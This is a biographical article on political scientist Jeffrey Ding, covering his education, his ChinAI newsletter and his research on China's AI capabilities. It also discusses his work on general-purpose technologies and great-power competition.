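# Jeffrey Ding: from Iowa and Oxford to George Washington University

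## Who Jeffrey Ding is and how he was educated (2012–2018)

Jeffrey Ding is an American political scientist who studies China's scientific and technological capabilities and how new technologies shift power between states. Since 2022 he has been an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University in Washington, D.C. He still held that rank in March 2026, when *Power Ploy* (Hatcher, 2026) announced his lecture at Ohio Wesleyan University.

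Much of his reputation comes from ChinAI, a newsletter he began in 2018. Most weeks he picks an article, blog post or government paper on AI by a Chinese writer, translates it, usually in full, and adds comments for readers who don't know Chinese. Michael Chui, who interviewed him for the McKinsey Global Institute podcast episode *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding* (listed under 2021 on Ding's CV), told him there was "a weird corner of the internet where everybody knows you".

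In his academic work, Ding argues that a state gains more national power from spreading a new technology through its economy than from inventing it first. He makes this argument most fully in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Princeton University Press, 2024). The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where Ding used to work, held an event called *Book Talk* (2024), at which the organisers contrasted the book with theories that focus on the moment of invention.

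The argument uses two terms from economics. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and needs complementary changes before it yields benefits. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention.

Electricity is the usual example, and Ding went through it step by step in the McKinsey interview. A steam-age factory had one central engine, which drove every machine on the floor through shafts and belts. When electric motors arrived, owners at first put one where the steam engine had stood and kept the shafts and belts. Then came "group drive", in which one motor powered a cluster of machines. Factories later gave each machine its own motor, which brought the largest gains but required a new layout for the whole building, and people had to learn new skills and drop old habits. Ding dates the benefits to the American productivity growth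 of the 1920s, some four decades after the first commercial power stations opened.

A country could have produced the inventor of the electric motor and still fallen behind one whose factories reorganised sooner, which is roughly Ding's claim about great powers. He told Chui that for the factory history he was mostly drawing on economists and economic historians, among them Paul David and Erik Brynjolfsson. Ding applies that history to rivalry between states. He regards AI as a technology of the same kind, though this is partly a forecast, since the complementary changes in the definition can take decades to show up.

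The table gives his posts and degrees. Oxford's DPhil is its doctorate, and its MPhil is a two-year research master's degree.

| Date | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | University of Iowa | Bachelor's degrees in economics, political science and Chinese |
| 2014 | Legislative Council, Hong Kong | Intern |
| Summer 2015 | US Department of State, Bureau of East Asian and Pacific Affairs | Intern |
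| Autumn 2015 | Peking University, Beijing | Study abroad |
| 2016–2018 | Magdalen College, Oxford | MPhil in International Relations, with distinction |
| From 2017 | Centre for the Governance of AI, Oxford | Intern, later lead researcher on China |
| By 2019 | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown University | Researcher |
| 2021 | University of Oxford | DPhil in International Relations |
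| Until 2022 | Center for International Security and Cooperation, Stanford University | Predoctoral, then postdoctoral fellow |
| Since 2022 | George Washington University | Assistant professor |

### Iowa, 2012–2016

Ding moved from Shanghai to Iowa City at the age of three and stayed there for university. He graduated from the University of Iowa in 2016 with three bachelor's degrees, in economics, political science, and Asian languages and literature (Chinese), and a certificate in international business.

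In April 2015, in his third year, Ding won a Truman Scholarship, which offers up to $30,000 for graduate study to students who show promise for public service. That month he also won a Udall Scholarship, worth $5,000, for undergraduates committed to careers in the environment, health care or tribal policy. The Truman went to 58 of 688 candidates that year, according to the University of Iowa's *Junior Jeffrey Ding wins 2015 Truman, Udall Scholarships* (2015), and only two Iowa students before him had won both awards. By November he also had a Boren Scholarship, a federal award for studying languages and regions that matter to US national security, though his 2021 CV dates it to 2016.

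Ding won a Rhodes Scholarship, which pays for study at Oxford, on 22 November 2015, while he was in Beijing. He was one of 32 Americans chosen from 869 applicants, and one of 90 scholars worldwide. According to the University of Iowa's *Jeffrey Ding excited to make the most of Oxford opportunity* (2015), no other Iowa student had won all three of the Rhodes, Truman and Udall scholarships.

His work experience up to then was in government. In 2014 he interned at Hong Kong's Legislative Council during that year's pro-democracy demonstrations. He wrote speeches for one of its members and developed voting models, according to his Rhodes House biography, *Jeff Ding*. In the summer of 2015 he interned in the State Department bureau that handles relations with China and its neighbours. The University of Iowa had announced that he would use the summer to explore diplomacy and the Foreign Service.

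Ding wrote in December 2015 that he planned to become a diplomat. His essay, *Studying abroad helps shatter cultural barriers*, appeared in *China Daily*, an English-language newspaper controlled by the Chinese Communist Party. In it he described his work as vice-president of Iowa's student government, where he helped set up an advisory board through which international students could raise complaints. About 60 percent of those students came from China. He was also a campus ambassador for the 100,000 Strong Foundation, which encourages Americans to learn Mandarin and study in China. Through the foundation he met Sarah Lande of Muscatine, Iowa, who had helped arrange a visit there by Xi Jinping in 1985, long before he became China's president, and who hosted him again in 2012. Ding wrote that her "citizen diplomacy" inspired his own ambition.

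That year Ding repeatedly named the environment as his subject within US-China relations. In April he told the University of Iowa that both of his scholarship applications shared the theme of how to make relationships last, whether between the two countries or between people and nature. This is slightly weaker evidence of his interest because the Udall rewards environmental commitment, which gave him a reason to show it, but there is other evidence. Ding had done field studies and interviewed farmers and agricultural experts for Iowa's Climate Narrative Project, and a nationally syndicated public radio program featured the results. At Peking University he chose a course in ecological economics. When he won the Rhodes, the Associated Press (2015) reported that much of his study had focused on ways for the two countries to work together on environmental problems.

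By the December essay, Ding's aim had become more general. He wrote that at Oxford he hoped to examine how the United States and China could cooperate "to build a more inclusive world". He did not mention AI in the essay or in any of the remarks that his university and the Associated Press reported that year.

### How he learned to read Chinese

Ding's later research relies on Chinese sources that most Western analysts of AI could not use or had not looked at. He learned Chinese in stages and with some effort.

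As a child in Iowa City, Ding spent three hours every weekend at a Chinese school in the basement of an apartment building, where he read textbooks and took dictation in Chinese characters. He told Chui that he is unsure whether English or Chinese is his first language, and he credited the classes with maintaining his Chinese. Chinese was one of his three majors at university.

The semester in Beijing was harder. Ding enrolled in Peking University's School of Economics through the Council on International Educational Exchange, an American study-abroad organisation, and took his courses in Mandarin alongside Chinese students. One was a three-hour evening class on Chinese approaches to foreign affairs, and he admitted in his essay that he spent most of it looking up words in a dictionary and nodding at what he hoped were the right moments. At first he could follow about 80 percent of what he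 heard in class, as Guo (2016), in *Iowa students in China face challenges fitting in*, reported from a blog post of his. The part he missed probably included the technical terms. To improve, he wrote down 20 pages of new vocabulary, made flashcards on his phone and went through them in spare moments.

The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, introduced Ding as a fluent Mandarin speaker when he testified before it in 2019. Ding was more modest in *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), an interview he recorded in London later that year for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Asked about his fluency, he joked that he could put things into Google Translate and correct them afterwards. The joke undersells his skill, because reliably correcting a machine's translation of a policy document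 requires reading the original well. It also fairly describes the job, which requires reading and judgment more than polished speech.

In the same interview he estimated that about 60 percent of his reading on China's AI was in Mandarin and 40 percent in English. He thought some of the best work was still in English, but that Chinese sources offered more volume, with far more appearing every day than foreign correspondents could cover. He compared relying on Western reporters for news of Chinese AI to a German relying on *Der Spiegel* for news of Silicon Valley. He was already "a little bit agnostic" about whether newcomers should spend years on the language, because machine translation was improving so quickly.

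Ding's background affected his research in China. He recalled that people at Peking University made allowances for the Chinese language skills of classmates who looked more American and made none for his. But he said they also treated him as something of an insider and trusted him with more information.

### Oxford and the turn to AI

Ding took up the Rhodes Scholarship at Magdalen College in 2016 and studied for the MPhil in International Relations, the degree he had named in his *China Daily* essay. He finished it with distinction in 2018. His thesis was on China's soft power in Africa. Soft power is the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for a state's ability to get what it wants by attracting others rather than threatening or paying them. The topic continued the interest in Chinese foreign policy that he had brought from Beijing. It suggests that the environment was no longer his main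 concern by then, and that AI had not yet become the focus of his degree work.

While Ding was working on his master's degree, the Centre for the Governance of AI was starting up in Oxford and advertised for interns interested in AI policy, preferably with Chinese-language expertise. "So I just threw my hat in the ring," he told Chui. The Centre set him to work on a report about AI development in China, which for some months overlapped with his writing about Africa for his degree.

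That account explains how he got the chance, but not why a student of diplomacy who had spent his undergraduate years on sustainability wanted to work on AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said the work was important because AI was central to economic development and military competition, and because Westerners projected so much onto China's AI that careful research could correct a good deal. But he gave these reasons for continuing about two years after he had begun, and they may not be what drew him to the subject.

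In March 2016, a few months before Ding went to Oxford, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Ding told Chui how the match raised the profile of AI in China, but he did not say that it had affected his own plans. From the way he tells the story, it seems that the vacancy came first and his interest grew with the work.

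One idea did carry over from the earlier period. In the *China Daily* essay, Ding had argued that each nation should understand the other's perspective well enough to argue for it without sharing it. He was writing about study abroad and diplomacy, but translating what Chinese writers say about AI, in full and in their own terms, serves the same purpose. On his website, Ding now lists great-power competition and cooperation in emerging technologies among his research interests, which still covers cooperation between the two countries but not the environment.

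## Research on China's AI at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI (2017–2020)

Ding's internship at Oxford began in October 2017 and grew into a research post that he held until January 2020, according to his 2020 CV. By mid-2019 he was the Centre's "China lead", according to the USCC's introduction of him. He was also working for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which listed him among its people when he testified that summer.

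The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) belonged to the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, including threats to its survival. AI safety became a main subject there in the 2010s. Sandberg (2024) recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI's researchers came to think a technical solution would not be enough, because getting people to develop and use AI safely was a separate problem. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, arrived in 2017 to start a programme on that problem. GovAI dates its founding to 2018.

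GovAI grew into FHI's largest team and became an independent non-profit in 2021 (in June, according to EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI*). Sandberg attributes the departure to restrictions imposed by Oxford's philosophy faculty. Dafoe was also moving to a senior job at DeepMind, which the university would not let him combine with his Oxford post. FHI stayed at Oxford. By its own account, the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Ding had been there in its best years, when it had around 40 staff.

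### *Deciphering China's AI Dream*

*Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding 2018), the report that the Centre had assigned to Ding, came out in March 2018, while he was still a master's student. It was prompted by a plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, had published in July 2017 to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The report combined Ding's own translations of Chinese policy texts with statistics from consultancies and industry reports.

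Ding pointed out that the Chinese term used for the plan's targets meant gross output, which includes sales to other industries as well as to final users. Some English accounts had described the targets as market sizes. The target for the "core" AI industry was 150 billion yuan by 2020, about ten times what one market research firm expected the industry to produce in 2017.

Ding divided AI development into four "drivers": hardware, data, research and algorithms, and the commercial AI sector. He then asked how China stood on each.

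China was trying to catch up in hardware by funding favoured companies and buying foreign ones, though the US government had begun to block such purchases. Chinese factories met less than 13 percent of the country's demand for integrated circuits. China had a great deal of data but kept it inside the country, which protected Chinese companies but stopped them from pooling data with foreign ones. Chinese researchers were already publishing more on deep learning than Americans were, but only about a quarter of Chinese researchers had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly half in the United States. Local governments and state-owned companies had put more than $1 billion into startups through 911 investment funds, none of which had yet sold a stake at a profit.

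He used this material against four beliefs that he considered myths. One was that China's AI planning began with the State Council's plan. Ding showed that the central government had made AI one of its science "megaprojects" five months before the plan, and that the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund one month before it. He later gave Chui another example in the McKinsey Global Institute interview. Two of China's leading facial recognition companies, Megvii and Yitu, were founded in 2011 and 2012, well before AlphaGo's victory. Ding still called that victory a turning point in how China saw AI, and his argument that planning began earlier is compatible with a change of pace after 2016.

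He also disputed the idea that Beijing ran everything from the top. An earlier plan had put four agencies in charge of the AI industry. The State Council's plan gave the job to an office under the science ministry and did not mention the other three, and within months the industry ministry had issued its own plan. In the McKinsey interview he added that local and provincial governments do more than half of China's public spending on science and technology. Hefei, an inland city, had built a cluster of speech-recognition companies around the company iFlytek and a local university, and Hangzhou a broader one around Alibaba. This seems the best supported of his four corrections, because it rests on documents and budgets.

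The evidence is thinner for his claim that China had a real debate about AI ethics and safety. Ding cited a book by Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, with a chapter calling for "strong regulations" on AI, and a seminar where legal scholars disagreed about how much to worry. These examples show that there was some debate, but not whether it influenced companies or officials, a question Ding left open. He also reported that of 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, only three worked at Chinese institutions, all in Hong Kong.

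### The AI Potential Index

Ding responded to the remaining myth, that China was winning an AI arms race, with his AI Potential Index, which estimates a country's share of the world's AI capabilities on a scale from 0 to 100. For each of the four drivers, he took statistics that were available for both countries, expressed them as percentages of the world total and averaged them. The index is the average of the four results. All the figures below cover 2012 to 2017.

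| Driver | Statistics | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share of semiconductor production; funding for makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip | 4 and 7.6, average 5.8 | 50 and 42.4, average 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20 | 5.5 |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts; presentations at a leading AI conference | 13.1 and 20.5, average 16.8 | 26.2 and 48.4, average 37.3 |
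| Commercial AI sector | AI companies; investment, 2012–2016; startup funding, 2017 | 23, 6.6 and 48, average 25.9 | 42, 43.4 and 38, average 41.1 |

The sums are then simple:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

On this index, China had about half of America's capabilities and led only in data. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, argued that this lead would outweigh China's other deficits because data would decide the contest. Ding used the index to ask how much more heavily data would have to count for Lu to be right.

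He multiplied each country's data score by a number *x*, divided its other three scores by *x*, and looked for the value at which the totals were equal:

20*x* + 48.5/*x* = 5.5*x* + 124.6/*x*

This gives 14.5*x*² = 76.1, so *x* is about 2.29. Because Ding had multiplied one side of the scale by *x* and divided the other by *x*, data's weight relative to each of the other drivers is *x*², or about 5.2. He slightly understated this as "over four times", reasoning that both adjustments were by more than two.

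But the result depends on the data score, which is the weakest part of the index. Ding had projections of China's share of the world's data but could not find matching ones for the United States, so he counted mobile users instead. His figure for America was 416.7 million, which is more than its population, so it must count subscriptions. He mentioned in a note that Chinese consumers made 50 times as many mobile payments as Americans. If, for illustration, payments were the measure and China scored 50 to America's 1, data would need only about 1.6 times the weight of each of the other drivers for the two countries to draw level, and Lu's view would look quite reasonable.

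Other entries are shaky too. Half of the hardware score comes from money raised by four chip companies, two in each country. The conference figures date from 2015, so they were already old by AI standards when Ding used them. China's three commercial figures range from 6.6 to 48 percent, and a different report that Ding cited put its share of world AI investment at 33 percent, five times the figure he used. Using that report's investment shares for both countries, however, raises China's index only to about 19 and leaves America's at 33. The broad finding holds even with considerable error in individual entries, provided one accepts the four drivers and their equal weights.

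Ding acknowledged much of this. He called the index a "first-cut" estimate, said the relative sizes mattered more than the exact numbers, and listed factors he could not quantify, such as data quality and exceptional researchers. A deeper problem is that the index measures what goes into developing AI and barely covers how widely factories, hospitals or offices use it. The spread of AI use became the main question in his later work on diffusion.

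By the time of the McKinsey interview, he no longer accepted the idea behind the data score. He told Chui that data is always specific to an application, and that having the most phone users doesn't help a country build self-driving cars. He believed that Waymo, the American self-driving company, had recently driven more simulated miles than real ones.

### The 2019 testimony

Ding had already dropped the single index when he testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) on 7 June 2019. He told the commissioners that "AI" covers so many things that a claim about who leads in it may not mean much. He instead compared China and the United States in three ways: by what each put into AI research and got out of it; by layer of the industry, from chips and basic software to finished applications; and by subfield, such as computer vision and language processing.

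Ding concluded that China was not about to overtake the United States, which kept its advantages in research quality, the foundational layers and several important subfields. CSET's summary of the hearing also records his view that China had been comparatively successful in adopting business applications. This breakdown is more informative than the figures of 17 and 33, because a government worried about chips would draw different lessons from it than one worried about consumer apps.

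The commissioners were more alarmed than Ding in their conclusions that November. They wrote that Chinese work on AI "could undermine US economic leadership" and give China an asymmetrical advantage in warfare, as TechNode (2019) reported. They agreed with Ding on some points, including China's weak chip industry and its speed in putting AI to use. Their disagreement was largely about what might come next, which a comparison of current capabilities could not settle.

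### How ChinAI began

While researching the 2018 report, Ding came across a 500-page book on China's AI strategy, the same one he cited on ethics. Tencent had written it with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. The book gives the other AI powers nicknames such as "'Defend the lead' America" and describes China as moving from "running after" to "setting the pace". Few Western analysts had read it. Ding translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them enough that he continued weekly, and the emails became the ChinAI newsletter.

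In *ChinAI Newsletter*, Ding describes the project as a bet that, on many questions about AI in China, the people with the most insight are Chinese and publish in Chinese. His sources include think tanks, newspapers and "self-media", the accounts that individuals run on Chinese platforms.

In the McKinsey Global Institute interview, Ding gave the example of an article he had translated about a company in Chengdu his audience had probably never heard of, and about how to make kitchen knives and similar goods with fewer defects. Leading Chinese manufacturers had a defect rate of about 1 percent, while the rate for similar products in Germany, South Korea or Switzerland could be as low as 0.2 or 0.3 percent. Cameras and machine learning could find the defects faster. Ding calls this "unsexy AI" and thinks it is as important as facial recognition, which gets far more press.

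Ding picks the pieces he enjoyed reading that week, so the newsletter isn't a representative sample of Chinese writing. Public sources also contain little information about military matters. In the 2018 report, he warned that much of what outsiders said about China's military AI was speculation, because the most sensitive projects are secret.

ChinAI had more than 4,000 subscribers when Ding testified in June 2019, and more than 12,000 by February 2023, according to the USCC's *Jeffrey Ding Bio* (2023). Ding's website gives a later, undated figure of more than 17,000.

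### The dispute over "arms race"

In November 2018 Ding and two other researchers reviewed *AI Superpowers*, by the venture capitalist Kai-Fu Lee, for *Foreign Affairs*. Lee, who had run Google's business in China, argued that most of the hard scientific work in AI was done. He thought the remaining task, turning algorithms into businesses, would favour China because it had hungry entrepreneurs, many competent engineers and a huge supply of data.

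In *Beyond The AI Arms Race*, Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding replied that recent progress in AI had come from a long series of small and medium-sized innovations, and that these were continuing. Basic research laboratories, where Lee conceded an American lead, would therefore remain important. Large language models, which grew out of research still under way in 2018, have since supported this argument. The reviewers also doubted that Chinese data would be very useful outside the settings that produced it. Records of what Chinese readers click on will help predict their later clicks, but it is hard to see how they would change the military balance.

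They also thought Lee was too impressed by the Chinese state. China's $150 billion semiconductor fund, which other analysts had cited as proof of the state's strength, had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone. They considered such exaggeration dangerous because a government that believed it was losing a race might deploy accident-prone weapons too early.

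In this exchange, it was Lee, not Ding, who argued that putting a technology to use would matter more than discovering it. Ding later made a similar argument in his book. By then he had come to accept half of Lee's premise and disagreed mainly about which country was better at putting technology to use.

Ding told Chui that he objected to the phrase "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon, and nobody speaks of an "electricity arms race". He also thought that people who talk of a race rarely say whether the two countries are competing for military advantage, economic growth or something else. In his view the goal was economic growth, because China needed higher productivity as its workforce shrank.

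Ding's own work still partly framed AI as a race. His AI Potential Index divides a fixed total among countries, so one can gain only if another loses, and a score of 100 would mean that a single country controlled all of AI. But in the same report, Ding argued that the drivers of AI development need not be zero-sum, and noted that the number of American-backed investments in Chinese AI startups had risen from 5 to 20 in a year.

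The best reply to Ding accepts his premise that AI is a general-purpose technology. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, likens AI to electricity and the combustion engine, and for that reason predicts many AI arms races instead of one. The engine is the more awkward comparison for Ding, because states raced to build the tanks and aircraft that it powered. His argument works well against the idea of one race for AI as a whole, but much less well against races in particular weapons, and he had himself described the Chinese military's investment in drone swarms and "intelligentized" missiles.

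Ding also objected that nobody says what the race is for. Kahl and Mitre have since answered this in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which counts at least five races between the United States and China, including one to innovate and another to bring AI into the economy. *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?*, published in The National Interest, rejects his estimate of China outright and calls the country a "full-spectrum peer competitor" in both commercial and military AI.

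Many scholars share Ding's objection to the phrase "AI arms race", and Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) introduces an anthology against it. He has had less success with governments. In July 2025 the Trump administration called its AI plan "Winning the AI Race", as Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* notes critically. That makes the phrase harder to dismiss as a mistake, since two governments that each arm for fear of the other are in an arms race, whatever technology they use.

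## Papers with Allan Dafoe, the Oxford doctorate and the book it became (2018–2025)

Ding objected to the phrase "arms race", but even if AI is not a weapon, governments still have to decide which technologies to compete over. He worked on this question with Allan Dafoe, who directed GovAI while Ding was there, and they published two papers together.

Dafoe had earlier been a professor at Yale, where, according to Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he studied peace between great powers and how reputation and honour can lead states into war. He is now Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance at Google DeepMind, according to GovAI's *Team*, which also lists Ding as one of GovAI's four board members.

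### What makes a technology strategic

Governments often call an industry "strategic" without explaining why. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative published a report on China's trade practices that mentioned "Made in China 2025", a Chinese plan for ten "strategic industries", 116 times. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a definition that fits on one line:

Strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

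Importance is how much a good contributes to a country's economy or armed forces. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make or buy the good, so the makers and buyers tend to ignore it. Nationalization here means the extent to which the externality affects one country and not its rivals, rather than state ownership, and an externality of this kind is "rivalrous". For example, a drug company that pays for basic medical research cannot charge for all the benefits, so it will do too little of it. The research may well deserve public money, but the findings also help patients in rival countries, so it gives no country much advantage.

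Because the formula multiplies the three factors, a good that scores near zero on one of them is not strategic, however important it is. American infantry platoons depend on the M240 machine gun, but most countries can easily make or buy such guns, so a head of government need not worry about them. Even nuclear weapons may score low, because states already give them full attention. The formula measures how badly firms and individual armed services would neglect a good if left to themselves, not how powerful the good is.

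Ding and Dafoe described three "logics" by which rivalrous externalities arise. Under the cumulative logic, early entrants build up experience or scale that latecomers can't easily match, so private investors hold back. China's aircraft engine makers still trail the leaders despite state support, because research is expensive and learning is slow. The infrastructure logic covers goods whose benefits spread through the whole economy. American railways let workers move, factories grow and fresh food reach distant cities, but no railway company could collect payment for all these benefits. The dependency logic applies when a country relies on a few suppliers for something it can't replace. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and in the First World War the British navy cut off Germany's supply.

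The two authors also sorted some important goods with simple yes-or-no scores:

| Logic | No significant externality | Externality that rivals share | Strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | Steel since the 1990s | ITER, a 35-nation nuclear fusion project | Aircraft engines |
| Infrastructure | Real estate | Publications in basic science | Recombinant DNA technology |
| Dependency | Wheat | Ozone | Integrated circuits |

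The logics can conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the British navy from coal to oil, he could expect faster ships with a longer range, but Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import the oil from distant countries. The formula includes both considerations but does not determine how to weigh them.

Ding and Dafoe applied their definition to the American response to Japan in the 1980s. In 1986 the US government treated the whole machine-tool industry as strategic and negotiated limits on imports from Japan and other countries. Many of these tools were standard products that several countries made, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing America's reliance on Japan. Ding and Dafoe thought the government should have concentrated on a few specialised tools that Japan did dominate, such as grinders for ceramics.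 Officials also missed their dependence on the clothing manufacturer Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fibre needed for missiles and rockets. When Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, the government and the aerospace industry had to negotiate a deal to keep it open.

These are good examples, but Ding and Dafoe chose them with hindsight and put no numbers into the formula. They said that the case illustrates the framework but does not test it. The framework is probably most useful as a checklist, because an official who wants to call an industry strategic has to say which externality is at stake and why rivals won't share it.

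### Electricity and armed forces

The 2021 paper lists electricity as an example of the infrastructure logic. In *Engines of power* (2023), Ding and Dafoe asked how electricity had affected armed forces and what that might mean for AI. They applied economists' account of general-purpose technologies, treating each branch of an armed force like an industry that has to find its own uses for the technology. They expected to find a long delay before the main effects, many modest applications instead of one decisive weapon, and an indirect gain from more productive factories.

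People at the time expected electrical weapons. One publication in 1889 described imagined engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield, and a magazine in 1911 carried a forecast that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores without warning. Armed forces instead used electricity mostly for searchlights, telephones, wireless telegraphy and controlling guns. On the new dreadnought battleships, electrical range finders and communications let officers direct all the heavy guns from one place and hit targets much further away.

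The first practical dynamos date from the 1860s, but even the leading armed forces did not widely adopt the two innovations that Ding and Dafoe traced until just before the First World War. Part of the delay was organisational. The US Navy could have begun using radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority on board. The armed forces also struggled to keep skilled people, since an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, compared with about $100 for a civilian with similar skills.

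Ding and Dafoe pointed to mass production as an example of the indirect effect. American factories built more than 250,000 aircraft in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electricity made such output possible, but so did America's size and its supplies of oil and steel, and Ding and Dafoe did not separate these causes.

Ding and Dafoe's most contentious claim in the paper is that a general-purpose technology can preserve or widen military gaps between countries, because an army needs a strong civilian industry behind it. The political scientists Daniel Drezner and Michael Horowitz had suggested that such technologies spread quickly between countries, because private firms drive them, and narrow those gaps.

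They compared Britain with Russia. The Russian military had tried hard to electrify. It trained scientists, subsidised firms and developed electric mines good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russia had no leading electrical company of its own and imported essential parts, which stopped arriving when war broke out. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones. The Germans could read detailed Russian marching orders, and they captured 100,000 men.

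Russia was also much poorer than Britain, which might explain the gap without any theory about electricity. To address this, Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines, which appeared at about the same time but had few uses. Russia did much better with these. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war, and its Bars-class boats sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, against 15 sunk there by British submarines. The comparison somewhat overstates Russia's performance, since Britain had only a small flotilla in the Baltic, but it does show that Russia could master a new military technology. However, a submarine fleet needs relatively few specialists, so a poor country can manage one more easily than it can manage electrification. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the gap came from a weak electrical industry or from weak industry in general.

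Ding and Dafoe expected AI's larger effects to come in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support, and thought autonomous weapons received too much attention. They thought countries with many AI engineers would benefit most, which could reinforce the existing balance of power. They also estimated that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its gestation period could last from the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s until around the 2050s. That date is the weakest of their three conclusions, because electricity required new power stations, wires and motors, while much AI software reaches its users over existing networks. They also warned that they had studied only one case and that AI differs from electricity in important ways, such as the autonomy of some systems.

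### The doctorate and its theory

Ding was a predoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) in 2020–2021 and a postdoctoral fellow there in 2021–2022. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence sponsored the first fellowship and, according to CISAC's *Jeffrey Ding*, the second as well.

In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *The rise and fall of great technologies and powers* (2021), he asked how technological revolutions lead to power transitions, in which one leading state overtakes another. He focused on economic power because, as he explained in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, a state can convert it into other kinds, including military strength and prestige.

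The standard answer was leading-sector theory, the view that a state rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. The state's firms enter these industries first and collect monopoly profits. If the theory is right, the advantage should appear while the industries are new and be concentrated in them.

Ding proposed that states overtake one another by spreading general-purpose technologies, so the gains should come decades after the invention and appear across many industries, most of them unglamorous. The two theories also call for different institutions. A country that wants to dominate one new industry needs outstanding scientists, advanced laboratories and close ties between them and a few firms. To spread a technology to every industry, it needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to local uses. Ding calls the schools, courses and technical associations that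 train these engineers "skill infrastructure", the part of his theory that a government can most directly act on.

All this depends on knowing which technologies are general-purpose. In a podcast interview with the Washington-based Economic Innovation Group (EIG, 2024), Ding offered a simple test using electric vehicles. He said advances in AI will transform the electric vehicle industry, but advances in electric vehicles are not transforming AI, so AI is the more general technology.

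### The book and its evidence

Ding expanded the thesis into his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and published an article version in *International Studies Quarterly* the same year. The book won the 2025 Lepgold Book Prize, which Ding describes in *Research* as an award for the best book in international relations. Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed it in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, a roundtable in the journal *Asia Policy*, and Ding replied. Ding and Dafoe had previously disputed Drezner's views on military gaps.

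Ding tested the two theories against three industrial revolutions. The first, in Britain, lasted from roughly 1780 to 1840. Leading-sector theorists credit Britain's rise to its cotton and iron industries. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), Ding replied that productivity and industrial output began to climb steeply only decades after inventions such as the spinning jenny. In his account, Britain overtook France and the Netherlands because mechanisation and the factory system spread across its industries. Mechanics' institutes, which gave evening lectures to working men, and associations of engineers helped supply the people to do this.

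The United States became the productivity leader in the second industrial revolution, from 1870 to 1914, even though Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry and outstanding scientists. Ding credits machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through much of American manufacturing. Leading-sector theorists, by contrast, treat Germany's rise as a model case.

Electricity plays little part in Ding's explanation because it did not raise American productivity until the 1920s, too late to explain how the United States had overtaken Britain by 1914. His explanation therefore depends on counting machine tools as a general-purpose technology, which is easier to do now than it would have been in 1870.

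Drezner made a related objection in the roundtable. If nobody can tell in advance which technologies will turn out to be general-purpose, he wrote, the theory explains the past but is of limited use for the present and future. Ding conceded that perfect forecasts are impossible but said that researchers are developing ways to identify such technologies early. One of them, Sergio Petralia, counts how many technical fields produce patents that use a given technology's vocabulary. This only partly answers the objection, because it measures how widely inventors are using a technology, while Ding's theory is about how widely everyone else uses it.

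### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

The third case is the most useful for choosing between the theories because they predict different outcomes. Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity* that American policymakers in the 1980s were gripped by fear that Japan would become the leading economic power. Japanese firms led in consumer electronics and semiconductors, so leading-sector theory implied that Japan would move ahead, but it did not. Ding attributes this to American businesses adopting computers more widely, helped by universities that trained large numbers of software engineers and computer scientists. Ding and Dafoe calculated that between 2000 and 2005 the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan.

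David Kang, a political scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that Japan's case needed this explanation. Japan had far fewer people than the United States, so it would have needed a much higher income per person to have the larger economy. Ding replied that he was interested in productivity among large economies, not in population, and that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s, Japan's output per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output at 71 percent.

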